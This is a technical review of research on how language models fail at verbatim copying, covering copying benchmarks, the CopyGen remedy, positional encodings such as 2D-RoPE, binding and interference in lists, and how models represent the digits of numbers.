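| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 56.0 | 77.2 | 97.4 | 99.2 | 82.5 |

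DeepSeek-V4-Pro copied 248 of the 250 keys perfectly but got only 79 of the 141 contract answers (56.03 percent) right. This is odd if the benchmark measures only copying, because English clauses should be easier to copy than random characters.

### Wrong tokens and wrong endings

Zhang and colleagues describe two main types of error. In an internal mismatch, the model writes a plausible but wrong token partway through the passage. In a boundary overrun, it copies the passage correctly but continues into the text that follows. They also give an example of the opposite boundary error, in which a model stopped after the first sentence of a laboratory procedure it should have copied in full. They don't break the scores down by type of error, so it isn't clear which is most common.

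To study these errors, they computed the source margin at each token:

source margin = logit of the next token in the source − highest logit of any other token

When the software always takes the most probable token, the model follows the source if the margin is positive and leaves it if the margin is negative. A wrong token inside a passage therefore has a negative margin by definition, but the size of that margin has to be measured. In Qwen3-8B, correctly copied tokens mostly had large positive margins, while at internal mismatches the right token was only slightly behind its rival. At overruns, where the model should already have stopped copying, the next source token was only slightly ahead.

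"Near zero" probably means small compared with the large margins of correct tokens, rather than nearly tied. At a margin of −0.1, the rival is only about 1.1 times as probable as the right token, so a model that drew its tokens at random would often pick the right one. If most failures had come from a single near tie, random draws should have corrected many of them. But when Zhang and colleagues had Qwen3-8B draw at random, with a setting that favours probable tokens, its literature score stayed between 75.9 and 76.6 percent, compared with 77.2 before. In another test, they added 1 to the margin of every source token once the output had matched the source for five tokens. This raised the score on keys only from 67.2 to 71.2 percent. Both changes could also have caused new errors that hid some of the gain.

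A small margin also doesn't show that the two tokens are similar. Since a logit is the dot product of the hidden state and an output vector, the margin can be written as

source margin = hidden state · (output vector of source token − output vector of rival)

The margin measures how close the model came to choosing the other token, not how much the two tokens resemble each other. It is small if their output vectors are nearly the same, but it is also small if the vectors are very different and the hidden state gives both tokens nearly the same score. In the three-word example from the first section, "canary" and "college" tie when the hidden state is (4, 4), although their output vectors are at a right angle.

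### A capital P in a random key

Zhang and colleagues picked two failures at random to examine in detail. In the first, the key contained "Gcw71Ho3IPvJ0x0Mk", but the model wrote "Gcw71Ho3IpvJ0x0Mk", with a lower-case p instead of a capital. It copied the surrounding tokens correctly, so it was copying from the right place. The margin for "IPv" was just below zero, and the model chose the wrong token.

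The edit distance between the two strings is 1, and it would be 0 if case were ignored. Keys of this kind use 64 different characters, so a wrong character drawn at random from the other 63 would be the same letter in the other case only 1 time in 63. One error can't establish a pattern, but the researchers didn't choose this one for being striking.

Word frequency isn't a good explanation for the error either. "IPv" is much more common than "Ipv" because it begins the internet protocol names "IPv4" and "IPv6", so a model that fell back on general patterns in text should have been more likely to produce the correct version. It seems more likely that the hidden state represented the letters well but their case less well. The two tokens may also have similar output vectors, which would make them easy to confuse.

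That part is a guess, because Zhang and colleagues didn't measure the distance between the two tokens' representations. The same goes for the other wrong tokens they call plausible. To test whether the tokens are close, one could compute the angle between the output vectors of the wrong and right tokens at each internal mismatch, then compare these angles with those for shuffled pairs of right and wrong tokens.

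### CopyGen

Zhang and colleagues propose a remedy called CopyGen, which leaves the model's weights unchanged and adds three small networks. These separately determine when to copy, how far to copy and when to stop.

1. **When to copy.** A program finds the longest run of tokens at the end of the output that also appears in the source. If the run is shorter than five tokens, the model writes the next token as usual. Otherwise, the first network uses the hidden state and the length of the run to decide whether to start copying.
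2. **How far to copy.** The second network proposes a number of tokens to copy from that point in the source. This is only a first guess, and it is often too long. On the literature task with Qwen3-8B, the median proposal was 197 tokens and the median length finally copied was 140.
3. **When to stop.** The program runs the proposed tokens through the model and computes the source margin at each one. The third network adds a correction of up to 8 in either direction. The program accepts the tokens up to the first one whose corrected margin isn't above zero.

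If the run appears at several places in the source, the program tests candidate continuations and chooses the one with the longest accepted stretch. If the program accepts none of them, the model writes a single token, and the same kind of correction is applied to tokens that would continue the source.

In the key, the correction raised the margin of "IPv" above zero, and CopyGen copied it correctly. In the second failure, the laboratory procedure ended too early. The next sentence began with "Control", which had a negative margin, and the correction raised that margin too. At a true boundary, the correction should instead lower the margin of the next source token below zero.

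CopyGen raised the three open models' average score from 51.9 to 70.3 percent. It was also about fifteen times as fast, because accepting a long passage takes fewer steps than writing it one token at a time.

Most of the gain in accuracy comes from the correction. Without it, Qwen3-8B averaged 60.5 percent, almost the same as the 60.3 percent it scored with no remedy. The correction also has to depend on the situation. Adding 1 to every margin helps at internal mismatches but makes overruns more likely. It raised the average on the three real-world tasks only from 58.0 to 59.5 percent, while the learned correction raised it to 72.9 percent. The learned correction uses the hidden state as well as the margin, so the hidden state seems to contain information about where the passage ends that the model doesn't fully use when choosing a token.

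Simple rules did much worse on some tasks because they don't specify where to stop. A rule that always copied the longest matching continuation of the source scored 92.9 percent on code, 12.4 percent on literature, and zero on contracts and keys. Another method allowed only tokens that would continue the source, which should prevent most internal mismatches, but the average score on keys stayed at 54.5 percent. Wrong tokens like the lower-case p may therefore be a minor cause of failure even on keys, though this depends on exactly what the method allowed.

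### What fine-tuning repairs

The researchers also fine-tuned the open models, which means training them further on examples of each task. Fine-tuning alone raised the average to 91.3 percent, far more than CopyGen did, and the two together reached 95.2 percent. The averages for the three models show that they help with different tasks:

| Method | Contracts | Literature | Code | Random keys | Average |
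|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original models | 13.7 | 62.3 | 76.9 | 54.5 | 51.9 |
| CopyGen | 23.6 | 86.4 | 82.7 | 88.4 | 70.3 |
| Fine-tuning | 95.0 | 90.6 | 98.3 | 81.3 | 91.3 |
| Fine-tuning and CopyGen | 95.3 | 90.8 | 99.0 | 95.7 | 95.2 |

CopyGen adds almost nothing to a fine-tuned model's score except on keys. The contrast is clearest for Qwen3-4B, whose contract score rose from 5.7 to 90.1 percent after fine-tuning on 658 contract examples, while its key score rose only from 53.6 to 56.0 percent after fine-tuning on 2,250 keys. The model could probably already copy the clauses and learned from the contract examples which text to include and how to lay it out. So few examples would be unlikely to produce such a large gain if the failures had been mainly in reproducing characters.

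The contract scores are a doubtful measure of copying, because an answer can fail when the model picks the wrong clause, omits a heading or puts a line break in the wrong place. In *Different Hallucinations calls for Different Solutions*, Pelgrom and Grahn sorted 644 mistakes by GPT-4o and 4,858 by another model, ARIA, on a task of extracting labelled values. They distinguished problems in identifying the requested information from problems in presenting the correct information, which exact match combines into one score.

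It also requires every clause in an answer to be right. Zhang and colleagues' printed example requires four clauses. If every test required four, and each clause succeeded or failed independently, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's score of 56 percent would correspond to about 87 percent accuracy per clause.

Some of the reference answers are also questionable. In the printed contract example, a document number from the foot of a page has ended up in the middle of a sentence, and the reference answer keeps it, so a model that left it out would fail. In the printed literature example, the article cites a source as "[33]" but the reference answer omits the citation, so a model that copied the passage perfectly would be marked wrong.

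If many literature answers are like this, that would explain why four models as different as Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-V4-Pro all scored between 77 and 80 percent on that task. It would also explain part of the gain from fine-tuning, since a model can learn from the examples to omit citation numbers.

Two more experiments support the objection. When the researchers trained CopyGen on the other two real-world tasks and tested it on contracts, Qwen3-8B stayed at 16.3 percent and Ministral-8B rose only from 19.2 to 21.3 percent. Much of CopyGen's gain on contracts therefore seems to require contract examples. When they reworded the instructions without changing the task, Qwen3-8B's literature score fell from 77.2 to 55.9 percent with one version, while its code score rose from 80.4 to 89.5 percent. The source text was the same, so these differences must come from how the model responded to the request.

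The objection doesn't explain all the failures. Each of the three small open models failed on more than 30 percent of the keys, which leave little room for choosing the wrong passage.

### Shorter quotations

Copying errors are easier to separate from selection errors when the model chooses what to quote. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, had fourteen models answer 222 medical questions from four clinical guidelines and support each claim with a short verbatim quotation. A quotation could begin and end anywhere, so a model couldn't return the wrong clause or run past a required end.

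DeepSeek-V4-Pro's quotations averaged 183 characters, and 93.0 percent of them matched the guideline exactly. The figure rose to 99.2 percent when the researchers accepted ellipses and small differences in capitals, spacing and symbols. Under this looser rule, all 1,065 quotations from Claude Opus 5 matched, but only 69.0 percent of those from the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 did. The best current models can evidently copy a sentence or so almost perfectly. Long clauses give them more opportunities for error, so copying errors may still have contributed to the contract failures.

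In *VetScore*, Kartáč, Tovarys and colleagues (2026) asked six models to answer 67 veterinary questions and support the answers with excerpts from research articles. The excerpts averaged 128 characters, and the share that appeared word for word on the cited lines ranged from 93 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 42 percent for Mistral Small 4. The researchers used Gemini 3.1 Pro to sort the unmatched excerpts into formatting differences, faithful paraphrases and fabrications. Its labels matched human labels in 89 percent of a sample of 100.

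Most of the unmatched excerpts differed only in formatting or were faithful paraphrases. Even for Mistral Small 4, paraphrases (about 23 percent of all excerpts) outnumbered excerpts with fabricated text (14 percent). The classifier judged the paraphrases close to the source in meaning, but nobody compared them with a chance baseline or looked inside the models. The paraphrases resemble what Llama-2-7b wrote with its token heads disabled, but a model whose token heads work normally may also paraphrase to condense a long sentence.

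### Copying numbers into a program

Copying errors can do more damage in data than in prose because readers are less likely to notice them. In *Verbatim Data Transcription Failures in LLM Code Generation* (January 2026), Haque, Gupta and colleagues tested whether models can copy a list of numbers into a Python program. The lists contained 100, 300 or 500 decimals such as 56745205.12641613782888039275. In one version of the task, the program had to store each number in a separate variable. In the other, it also had to add the numbers up. Eleven open models, with 3 to 236 billion weights, did each version 100 times at each list length, for a total of 6,600 runs.

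| Numbers in the list | Average share copied exactly | Runs with every number correct |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.5% | 909 of 2,200 |
| 300 | 15.7% | 0 of 2,200 |
| 500 | 7.1% | 0 of 2,200 |

Even a small error rate adds up over a long list. If a model copies each number correctly with probability q, and the errors are independent, it copies all N numbers correctly with probability q^N. For q = 0.999, this is 90 percent for 100 numbers and 61 percent for 500. But the models did much worse than this formula predicts. gpt-oss-20b copied all 100 numbers correctly in about 99 percent of its runs, so it should have copied all 300 correctly in about 97 percent (0.99³), but it never copied all 300 correctly.

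Haque and colleagues identify two kinds of failure that could explain the collapse. In partial transcription, the model copies many of the numbers but not all. The best run with 500 numbers, by gpt-oss-120b, contained 271. In what they call derailment, the output looks like code but contains none of the numbers. This happened in 45 percent of the runs with 300 numbers and 57 percent of those with 500. The model gpt-oss-20b failed in both ways. With 300 numbers, its median run contained 214, but a quarter of its runs contained none.

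Haque and colleagues suggest that models lose track of which numbers they have already written, a problem related to their failures on repeated strings. They also mention output length limits as a possible cause of partial transcription. Software that cut off long prompts could also cause derailment, since the model would then lack part of the list or the instructions. The researchers didn't analyse the raw outputs, so they couldn't tell these causes apart.

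The study can't show how many errors were near misses, because the checking program searched the output for each number as an exact string. A number with one wrong digit counted as missing, just like a number the model never wrote. A model that shortened every number to the 17 or so digits that Python normally keeps would have scored zero. The program did not penalize numbers in the wrong order or extra numbers that the model added.

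### Leaving exact copying to ordinary programs

Haque and colleagues recommend using the model to plan the work and ordinary programs to produce and check the exact text. For a list of constants, the model can write code that loads the numbers from a file instead of copying them. If the numbers must be in the code, a program can count them and compare checksums. A checksum is a short value computed from the data, and it will almost certainly change if any digit does. A program can similarly insert quotations.

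*Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes an editing tool that can work with an inexact copy. To change part of a file, the model supplies the old text and its replacement. The tool first looks for an exact match, and if it finds none, tries eight looser comparisons that ignore details such as spacing and indentation. When one succeeds, the tool uses the old text from the file instead of the model's copy. A small spelling error then does no harm, because the model's copy only has to identify the right place. But the loosest comparisons mainly require the first and last lines to match, so the tool could still change the wrong block if a file contains two similar ones.

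## Losing the place in repeated strings and long lists

Medieval scribes sometimes left out a passage because two lines ended in the same word. After copying the first line, the scribe looked back at the page, found the second, and carried on from there. Language models make similar mistakes. They write text that appears in the source, unlike the lower-case p in the random key, but they take it from the wrong place. The wrong text can be close to the target in position even when it is unrelated in meaning.

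### Copying strings of two symbols

In *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.6 Plus in June 2026. In one task, the models had to copy strings made of two symbols, such as 0 and 1. The strings were 128 to 4,095 symbols long, well within the models' context windows. Each symbol was a single token for the model being tested, so tokenization can't explain the errors.

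Some of the strings were random, with 95 percent a's and 5 percent b's. Others came from a procedure that starts with one symbol and repeatedly replaces the string with two copies of itself, separated by a random symbol. For example, 0 can become 010 and then 0100010. In a second task, the models turned 200 to 500 numbers into a Python list. The numbers repeated a cycle of 2 to 10 values, imitating measurements of a regular signal such as a pendulum's swing.

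An answer counted as correct only if the whole sequence matched. All five models failed on a substantial share of the inputs, and each became less accurate as the sequences got longer, often falling well below 50 percent. Part of this decline comes from the scoring, since even a small error rate adds up over a long string, as it did with the lists of decimals.

In a further test, Wen and colleagues kept the length at 1,000 symbols and varied only the repetition. They repeated a random block of 4, 6, 8 or 10 symbols to fill the string, then flipped each symbol with a fixed probability. With 2 percent flips, about 85 percent of 8-symbol blocks stay intact, and with 10 percent flips, about 43 percent do. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.6 Plus all copied less accurately when more blocks stayed intact. This is surprising because a string with few flips is more regular, and a person would probably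 find it easier to copy.

A model could fail this test by losing count of the blocks, or by replacing a flipped symbol with the one that usually appears there. The exact-match score doesn't distinguish between these errors. In the number lists, the cycle repeats without exceptions, so if a model slipped from one cycle to the same point in another, the only visible error would be a list that was too long or too short.

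### Matching by position and matching by context

Wen and colleagues describe two ways to copy a string. In position-based copying, the model writes the tenth symbol by finding the tenth symbol of the source. In context-based copying, which is how induction heads work, the model takes the last few symbols it has written, finds the same sequence in the source, and writes the symbol that follows it.

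Context-based copying goes wrong when the same sequence occurs twice. Suppose the source is 0010011 and the model finds its place by matching the last three symbols it wrote. Once it has written 001, it finds that sequence at positions 1 to 3, followed by 0, and at positions 4 to 6, followed by 1.

| What the model does | Output |
|---|---|
| Always picks the right match | 0010011 |
| Jumps ahead from the first 001 to the second | 0011 |
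| Jumps back once from the second 001 to the first | 0010010011 |

Each jump covers three positions. After the jump, every symbol correctly continues the source from the new place, so the nearby symbols give the model no sign of an error. If the model jumped back every time, it would repeat 001 forever.

Matching four symbols instead of three would prevent the error in this string. In random text, a short context is usually enough to identify the right place. There are about 11.9 million possible sequences of five lower-case letters, so a random string of 1,000 letters probably won't repeat any of them. But there are only 32 sequences of five binary symbols, and each occurs about 31 times in a random string of 1,000 binary symbols. If a block repeats hundreds of times, even a very long context matches many places.

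Position-based copying would avoid the problem, but it is awkward for current models. Most use rotary position embedding (RoPE), which rotates the vectors that attention compares by an angle that depends on their position, so the comparison depends on how far apart two tokens are. A head can easily learn to attend to the token 500 places back, but when a model copies a string, the distance between a symbol and its copy depends on the string's length. Wen and colleagues proved that no one-layer model with this kind of encoding can copy every binary string of up to five symbols. They also proved that a two-layer model can copy much longer strings, so larger models probably fail because of what they learned in training rather than because the task is beyond them.

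Models that the researchers trained from scratch seem to mix the two methods. In one small model, some attention went to the markers before and after the source, which would help establish position, and some followed the pattern of an induction head. When the model copied one string wrongly, its last layer attended to the right symbol but also, at regular intervals, to wrong symbols near it. This is the most direct evidence that the wrong symbol comes from a nearby position, but it is based on attention maps of a tiny model on a few examples. For GPT-5.5 and the others, the explanation is an inference from the effects of length and repetition.

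### Giving each token a row and a column

Wen and colleagues propose a remedy, 2D-RoPE, which gives each token a row number and a column number and starts a new row at each line break. If the source is on one line and the copy on another, a symbol and its copy are in the same column, or a fixed number of columns apart, however long the string is. Copying by position then requires only a fixed step.

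To test this, they trained models with up to 1.4 billion weights on ordinary text, once with RoPE and once with 2D-RoPE. They then fine-tuned the models to copy strings of up to about 1,000 symbols. The table shows the percentage of random strings that the largest models copied exactly when one of the two symbols was more common than the other.

| Encoding | 1,000 symbols | 2,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 |
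|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoPE | 99.6 | 26.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 2D-RoPE | 100.0 | 100.0 | 92.0 | 61.8 |

The two models did about equally well on tests of common-sense reasoning, so the new encoding doesn't seem to harm other abilities. Since the models differ only in how they represent position, the result supports the view that ordinary models lose their place. The evidence is weaker for strings with built-in repetition, because the paper's tables give inconsistent results for them. One table gives 87.3 percent for the 2D-RoPE model at 8,000 symbols, and another gives 1.8 percent for the same model and length.

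The method also depends on line breaks. When the researchers separated the source and copy with an asterisk instead of a line break, most of the advantage disappeared. A variant that learns where rows begin kept the advantage, but they tested it only on small models.

### Runs of a single letter

To copy a string of one repeated letter, a model only has to get the length right. In *Copying Under Repetition*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked models to copy random strings of 30 to 3,000 letters, strings made of runs averaging about 100 letters, and strings of a single repeated letter. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.5 copied random letters almost perfectly but often wrote too many or too few when letters repeated.

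Some of these errors were large. Kutomanov (2026) reports in *Degradation of Language Models under Controlled Load* that for a string of 300 identical letters, Qwen3.5 wrote 224 letters in one case and 79,984 in another. The experiment allowed 20,000 tokens of output, and a tokenizer often packs four repeated letters into one token, so the longer output probably ended only because it reached the limit. Qwen3.5 also returned nothing for 69 of the 250 single-letter strings.

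Guo, Yang and colleagues offer a partial explanation. Each further copy of the letter adds an identical term to the sums that attention computes. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so after enough letters, adding one more no longer changes the rounded result. The model then computes the same logits at every step and keeps writing the letter. They proved this for models in which position enters only as an attention bias that levels off with distance. The proof doesn't cover RoPE, but the small RoPE models they trained had the same weakness. These models copied 97 percent of random strings of nearly 2,000 letters, but only 26 percent of equally long strings of one repeated letter.

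One proposed remedy records how far each token is from the start of the source or copy. It stores only the remainders of that distance after division by 5, 7, 11 and 13, which together distinguish 5,005 distances (5 × 7 × 11 × 13). Small models trained this way on strings of up to 2,000 letters copied strings of up to 5,000 letters almost perfectly. At 5,008 letters, they copied 0.35 percent of random strings correctly. The 1st and 5,006th letters have the same four remainders, so the model confuses them although they are thousands of letters apart. How easily a model confuses two places therefore depends on how it represents position, and their distance in the text is only a rough guide.

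Neither study covers the models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have released since. Wen and colleagues also turned reasoning off or kept it low for three of their five models. A model that reasons at length or runs a short program may avoid the problem.

### Who loves pie?

Lists of facts can cause a similar confusion. To answer "What does Tim love?" from a list of people and what they love, a model has to match Tim with the right item, which researchers call binding. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) studied binding in nine open models with 2 to 72 billion weights.

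In their example, the model reads that Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and has to say what Tim loves. It could find the answer through any of three mechanisms:

- **Positional:** Tim is in the fourth pair, so the model takes the item in the fourth pair.
- **Lexical:** the hidden state at "tea" carries a mark that links it to Tim, so the model looks for the item with Tim's mark.
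- **Reflexive:** the model has a pointer to "tea" itself and uses it to find that word in the list.

The reflexive mechanism helps the model answer questions such as "Who loves tea?" Attention only moves information forward, so the hidden state at "Tim" can't contain a mark for "tea", which comes later. But the hidden state at "tea" can carry a pointer back to "Tim", which the model can retrieve when it processes the question.

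In an ordinary run, all three mechanisms give the same answer. To separate them, Gur-Arieh and colleagues used patching. They wrote another prompt in which Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and asked what Ann loves. They saved the hidden state at the last token of this prompt, from the layer just before the model retrieves the answer, and inserted it into the run on the original prompt.

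| What the inserted state conveys | Where it leads in the original list | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Positional: the second pair | Joe's pair | jam |
| Lexical: Ann | Ann's pair | ale |
| Reflexive: a pointer to "pie" | Pete's pair | pie |
| Nothing that affects the answer | Tim's pair | tea |

An answer of "pie" could also mean that the inserted state already contained the answer. To test this, the researchers changed Ann's item in the second prompt to "cod", which isn't in the original list. The model didn't answer "cod" when they patched at the same layer, but it did when they patched one layer later. So the state at the earlier layer held a pointer that the model still had to follow.

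With 20 groups in the list, the positional mechanism worked well at the beginning and the end but poorly in the middle. In gemma-2-2b-it, a small Google model, it accounted for only about 20 percent of the answers for middle groups. Many of the answers that none of the three mechanisms predicted came from groups near the position indicated by the inserted state, and such answers became rarer with distance from that position. If the state indicated the tenth group, for instance, the model might answer from the ninth or the twelfth. The lexical and reflexive mechanisms each raised the logit of only a single item.

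The researchers combined these findings in a simple formula for the score of the item in group i:

score of i = positional weight × (bell curve centred on the indicated position) + lexical weight if i is the lexical match + reflexive weight if i is the reflexive match

The bell curve widens for groups in the middle of the list. The paper reports 95 percent agreement between the formula and gemma-2-2b-it, a score of 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1. The score measures how closely their probability distributions over the 20 groups match, not how many answers the formula predicted. Giving every group the same probability scored 0.50, and a formula that relied only on the exact position scored 0.44. Replacing the bell curve with a single spike reduced the score to 0.85, so the blurring improves the fit.

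Answers clustered around the indicated position only when the researchers intervened to make the three mechanisms disagree. Normally the mechanisms agree and the model is usually right. In one test, the unaltered model answered 98 percent of the questions correctly. If the lexical and reflexive mechanisms failed, only the blurred position would be left, so the errors would likely be neighbouring items. When the inserted pointers referred to words missing from the list, the answers scattered around the indicated position. Filler sentences between the groups also weakened the lexical mechanism and further blurred the positional one, so long documents should produce more of these errors. But the study doesn't count the errors that unaltered models make.

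*TimeStampEval* (2025) reports natural errors when models have to find a quotation in a transcript. Small models often missed the place completely, middle-sized models were more often off by one, and the largest models got many of those cases exactly right. A random guess in a long transcript would rarely be off by only one, so the middle-sized models must have had some information about the right place. Off-by-one errors were uncommon when the question came before the transcript.

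### Old values of the same item

The most complete counts of natural errors come from tests in which a value changes several times. For example, a patient's record might give a blood pressure of 120, then 128, then 125, and the model has to report the latest. When older information disrupts the recall of newer information, psychologists call this proactive interference.

Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, gave models a stream of updates to 46 items, with 3 to 400 updates for each, and asked for the last value of every item. Accuracy fell roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of updates, so each doubling lowered it by about the same number of percentage points. It fell more slowly for larger models. A control experiment kept the length of the input fixed and varied only how many items the model had to report. Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta, was almost always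 right with two items and less than 5 percent right with all 46, so length alone can't explain the failures.

The wrong answers changed as the number of updates grew. With few updates, most were near misses in position, meaning values from just before the right one. With more updates, they came from much earlier in the stream. With very many, the models often returned values that had never appeared, and a large share of the other errors came from the first few updates.

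Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Changes*, counted the errors of Qwen2.5-7B on a similar task. Of 333 wrong answers, 331 were old values of the right item, two were other values from the input, and none was invented. Guessing among the right item's values would produce much the same result. Better evidence for closeness in position is that the model gave the most recent old value more often than it would if it picked an old value at random. In tests with up to 64 old values, GPT-4o made seven errors, and each was one of the two most recent old values.

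Position itself affects recall, even when the messages are identical. Moving a remark about an old preference closer to the question raised the rate at which Qwen2.5-7B returned an old value from 14.8 to 36.7 percent, although the remark said that the preference was out of date. GPT-4o never returned an old value with the remark in either position.

Chattaraj and Raj (2026), in *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, tested 39 models and found instead that wrong answers favoured the earliest values. Less than 1 percent of the wrong answers were invented values, and over 97 percent gave no sign of uncertainty. Guo, Fang and colleagues attribute the contrast to a difference in procedure. Wang and Sun's results suggest that the number of updates matters too, since they found recent values with few updates and the earliest ones with many. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found position clearest at both ends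 of a list, which might also make the first value a likely wrong answer. Errors in this kind of task are nearly always values of the right item, but not necessarily neighbouring ones.

When the model answers with an old value, its hidden states often still contain the current one. Guo, Fang and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads hidden states, to pick the current value from 21 candidates. When Qwen2.5-7B answered with an old value, the probe still gave the current one an average probability of 84.8 percent. With shuffled labels, probes gave it about 3 to 6 percent. These results do not show that the model uses the information.

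The same study traces the error to attention, which can give more weight to old values than to the current one. Together, old values can receive more attention than the current value even if each receives much less. Suppose the current value's attention score is 3 higher than each old value's, which gives it about 20 times the weight of any one of them. The current value then receives 95 percent of the total attention given to it and the old values if there is one old value, 50 percent if there are 20, and 24 percent if there are 64.

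To test whether attention causes the errors, the researchers raised selected heads' attention scores for the current value and lowered those for the old ones. In Llama-3.1-8B, this corrected 395 of 467 old-value errors without spoiling any correct answer. In Qwen2.5-14B, a simpler version with a fixed adjustment corrected only 13 of 491. The method isn't a practical remedy, because a program has to identify the current value beforehand. But the test supports the explanation that the model retrieves a value from the wrong place, so the wrong value can be quite unlike the right one. In the three-word example, noise instead tips the hidden state towards a similar output vector.

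Newer models mostly solve the simple version of the task. With 256 old values, GPT-4o returned one of them on 32 of 36 prompts, while GPT-5 and Gemini answered all 36 correctly. Harder versions still cause failures. Guo, Fang and colleagues wrote logs of 2,048 operations that moved parcels between slots or made similar changes, and asked for the current contents of a slot. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 9 of 40 questions correctly and Claude Opus 4.8 answered 18, although both got all 40 right when they saw only the final state. Answering from the log requires following a chain of moves, so the failures may come from faulty tracking as well as from retrieving an old value.

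### Separating a lost place from a wrong word

When a model loses its place in a list, a single error can look like a series of wrong words. Suppose the source reads "lamp, otter, brick, plum, chair" and the model leaves out "otter". A program that compares the two lists word by word finds "brick" instead of "otter", "plum" instead of "brick", "chair" instead of "plum", and nothing instead of "chair". It counts four errors although the model made only one, and three of them look like confusions between neighbouring items. A program that first aligns the lists, as edit distance does, finds a single omission.

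Kutomanov uses alignment to separate these cases. The models had to copy a text of unrelated words while replacing some of the words according to a list of rules. A model could lose its place in the text, keep its place but make the wrong replacement, or change a word that no rule covered, which Kutomanov calls a misfire. Kutomanov measured each kind of error separately in seven models, including GPT-4o mini and Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite. Most of the seven were small or inexpensive.

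The distinction greatly changed the interpretation of earlier results for GPT-4o mini, which came from a line-by-line comparison. Of the words that should have stayed the same but seemed damaged, 74 percent came after the answer had lost its line structure. In some lines, more than half of the words that should have stayed the same had changed, which suggests that the lines no longer corresponded. These lines contained 99 percent of the cases in which one source word seemed to have replaced another, so almost all of these apparent confusions came from comparing the wrong lines. The same lines contained only 33 percent of the misfires, most of which seem to be real errors in applying a rule.

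The models lost their place far more often when they had to replace more words. Raising the replacement rate from its lowest level to every word multiplied the odds of losing the place by 100 in the least affected model and by 5.7 trillion in the most affected. These factors come from fitted curves, so the largest mainly indicates that the model went from almost never losing its place to almost always losing it. Context-based copying would explain why more replacements led to more errors. Once a model has replaced most of the words, the last few words it wrote no longer match anything in the source, so it has little to find its place by. Kutomanov didn't examine the models' internals, so this explanation is a conjecture.

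## Wrong numbers that share digits with the right one

As with the population of Arden in the first section, a wrong number can be close to the right one in its digits but far from it in value, or the reverse. We may therefore be able to learn something about how a model represents numbers from a large set of its wrong ones. In the table, the right number is 347.

| Wrong answer for 347 | Edit distance | Difference in value | What many such errors would suggest |
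|---|---|---|---|
| 447 | 1 | 100 | The model represents each digit separately and got one wrong |
| 350 | 2 | 3 | The model represents the value as a quantity and was slightly off |
| 348 | 1 | 1 | Either of these |
| 3470 | 1 | 3,123 | The model lost count of the digits |
| 612 | 3 | 265 | The model guessed, or took the number from somewhere else |

### Sums of seven numbers

The best-known evidence comes from arithmetic. Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, gave Llama 3 8B 5,000 sums of seven numbers with totals of up to 1,000. Most of the wrong totals were off by a multiple of 10 or 100. In sums of four to eight numbers, about 80 percent of the wrong totals had only one wrong digit, often not the last. For example, when the right total is 833, the model is more likely to write 633 or 823 than 831 or 834. This is surprising because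 the model has a single token for every number from 0 to 999, so it doesn't write these totals digit by digit.

A model that guessed totals at random would rarely get only one digit wrong, since only 27 of the 999 wrong answers between 0 and 999 (less than 3 percent) differ from the right one in a single digit. But a model that represented a total's value slightly inaccurately would also make many one-digit errors, because being off by 1 changes only the last digit nine times out of ten. Errors of a multiple of 10 or 100 are therefore better evidence that the model represents digits separately than the 80 percent figure is.

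Even these errors could come from the way the model adds. Someone who adds seven numbers on paper, column by column, and carries 2 instead of 3 will be off by exactly 10 or 100. Levy and Geva also tried a task without addition, in which the model had to pick the larger of two numbers that differed in only one digit, such as 121 and 171. The model was wrong 8 percent of the time when the hundreds differed, 3 percent when the tens differed and 6 percent when the units differed. If it compared values, it should have done best on the hundreds, where the gap is largest.

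### Digits on a circle

Levy and Geva trained probes on language models' hidden states to look for separate digits. Each probe predicted one digit of a number by mapping the hidden state to a point on a circle, with the digits 0 to 9 spaced evenly around it. They trained the probes on 1,800 of the numbers up to 2,000 and tested them on the other 200. On average across layers, the probes got every digit right for 91 percent of the numbers in Llama 3 8B and 92 percent in Mistral 7B, which has a separate token for each digit. Probes for most other number bases scored below 20 percent. A probe that placed all 2,000 numbers on a single circle was right less than 1 percent of the time.

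They then tested whether Llama 3 8B uses these digits. Given a prompt such as "375 + 0 =", the model normally repeats the number. The researchers moved the point for one digit to the opposite side of its circle, which should change that digit by 5 and turn 375 into 325, for example. The model wrote exactly the intended number in 10 to 15 percent of cases, compared with 0.1 percent for a random replacement, and about half of its answers were at least close. It therefore seems to use the digits on these circles, but probably has other information about the number too.

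Levy and Geva suggest that storing numbers as separate digits protects a model from noise. If it stored 120 as a quantity, a 1 percent error would turn it into 121. If it stored three digits, a 1 percent error in each would change none of them. But noise large enough to change a digit can make the result wrong by 10 or 100. One could test this explanation by checking whether 9 turns into 0 as often as into 8, since both are next to 9 on the circle.

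### Value and digits together

Whole values may still be there even when they can't be read from a single circle, where 2,000 numbers would sit less than a fifth of a degree apart. In *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025) used a probe that combines waves of many lengths. A wave that repeats every ten numbers can identify the last digit, and slower waves can narrow down the rest, much as the hands of a clock combine to give the exact time. They applied the probe to embeddings, the lists of numbers that a model starts from for each token, in open models with 1 to 72 billion weights. In nearly all of these models, the probe almost perfectly identified numbers it hadn't been trained on.

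So models may represent a number's value and digits together, and disturbing one wave could then change one digit without changing the others. But waves aren't necessary for good arithmetic. OLMo 2 32B got only 0.05 percent of additions wrong, even though its embeddings mostly lack waves.

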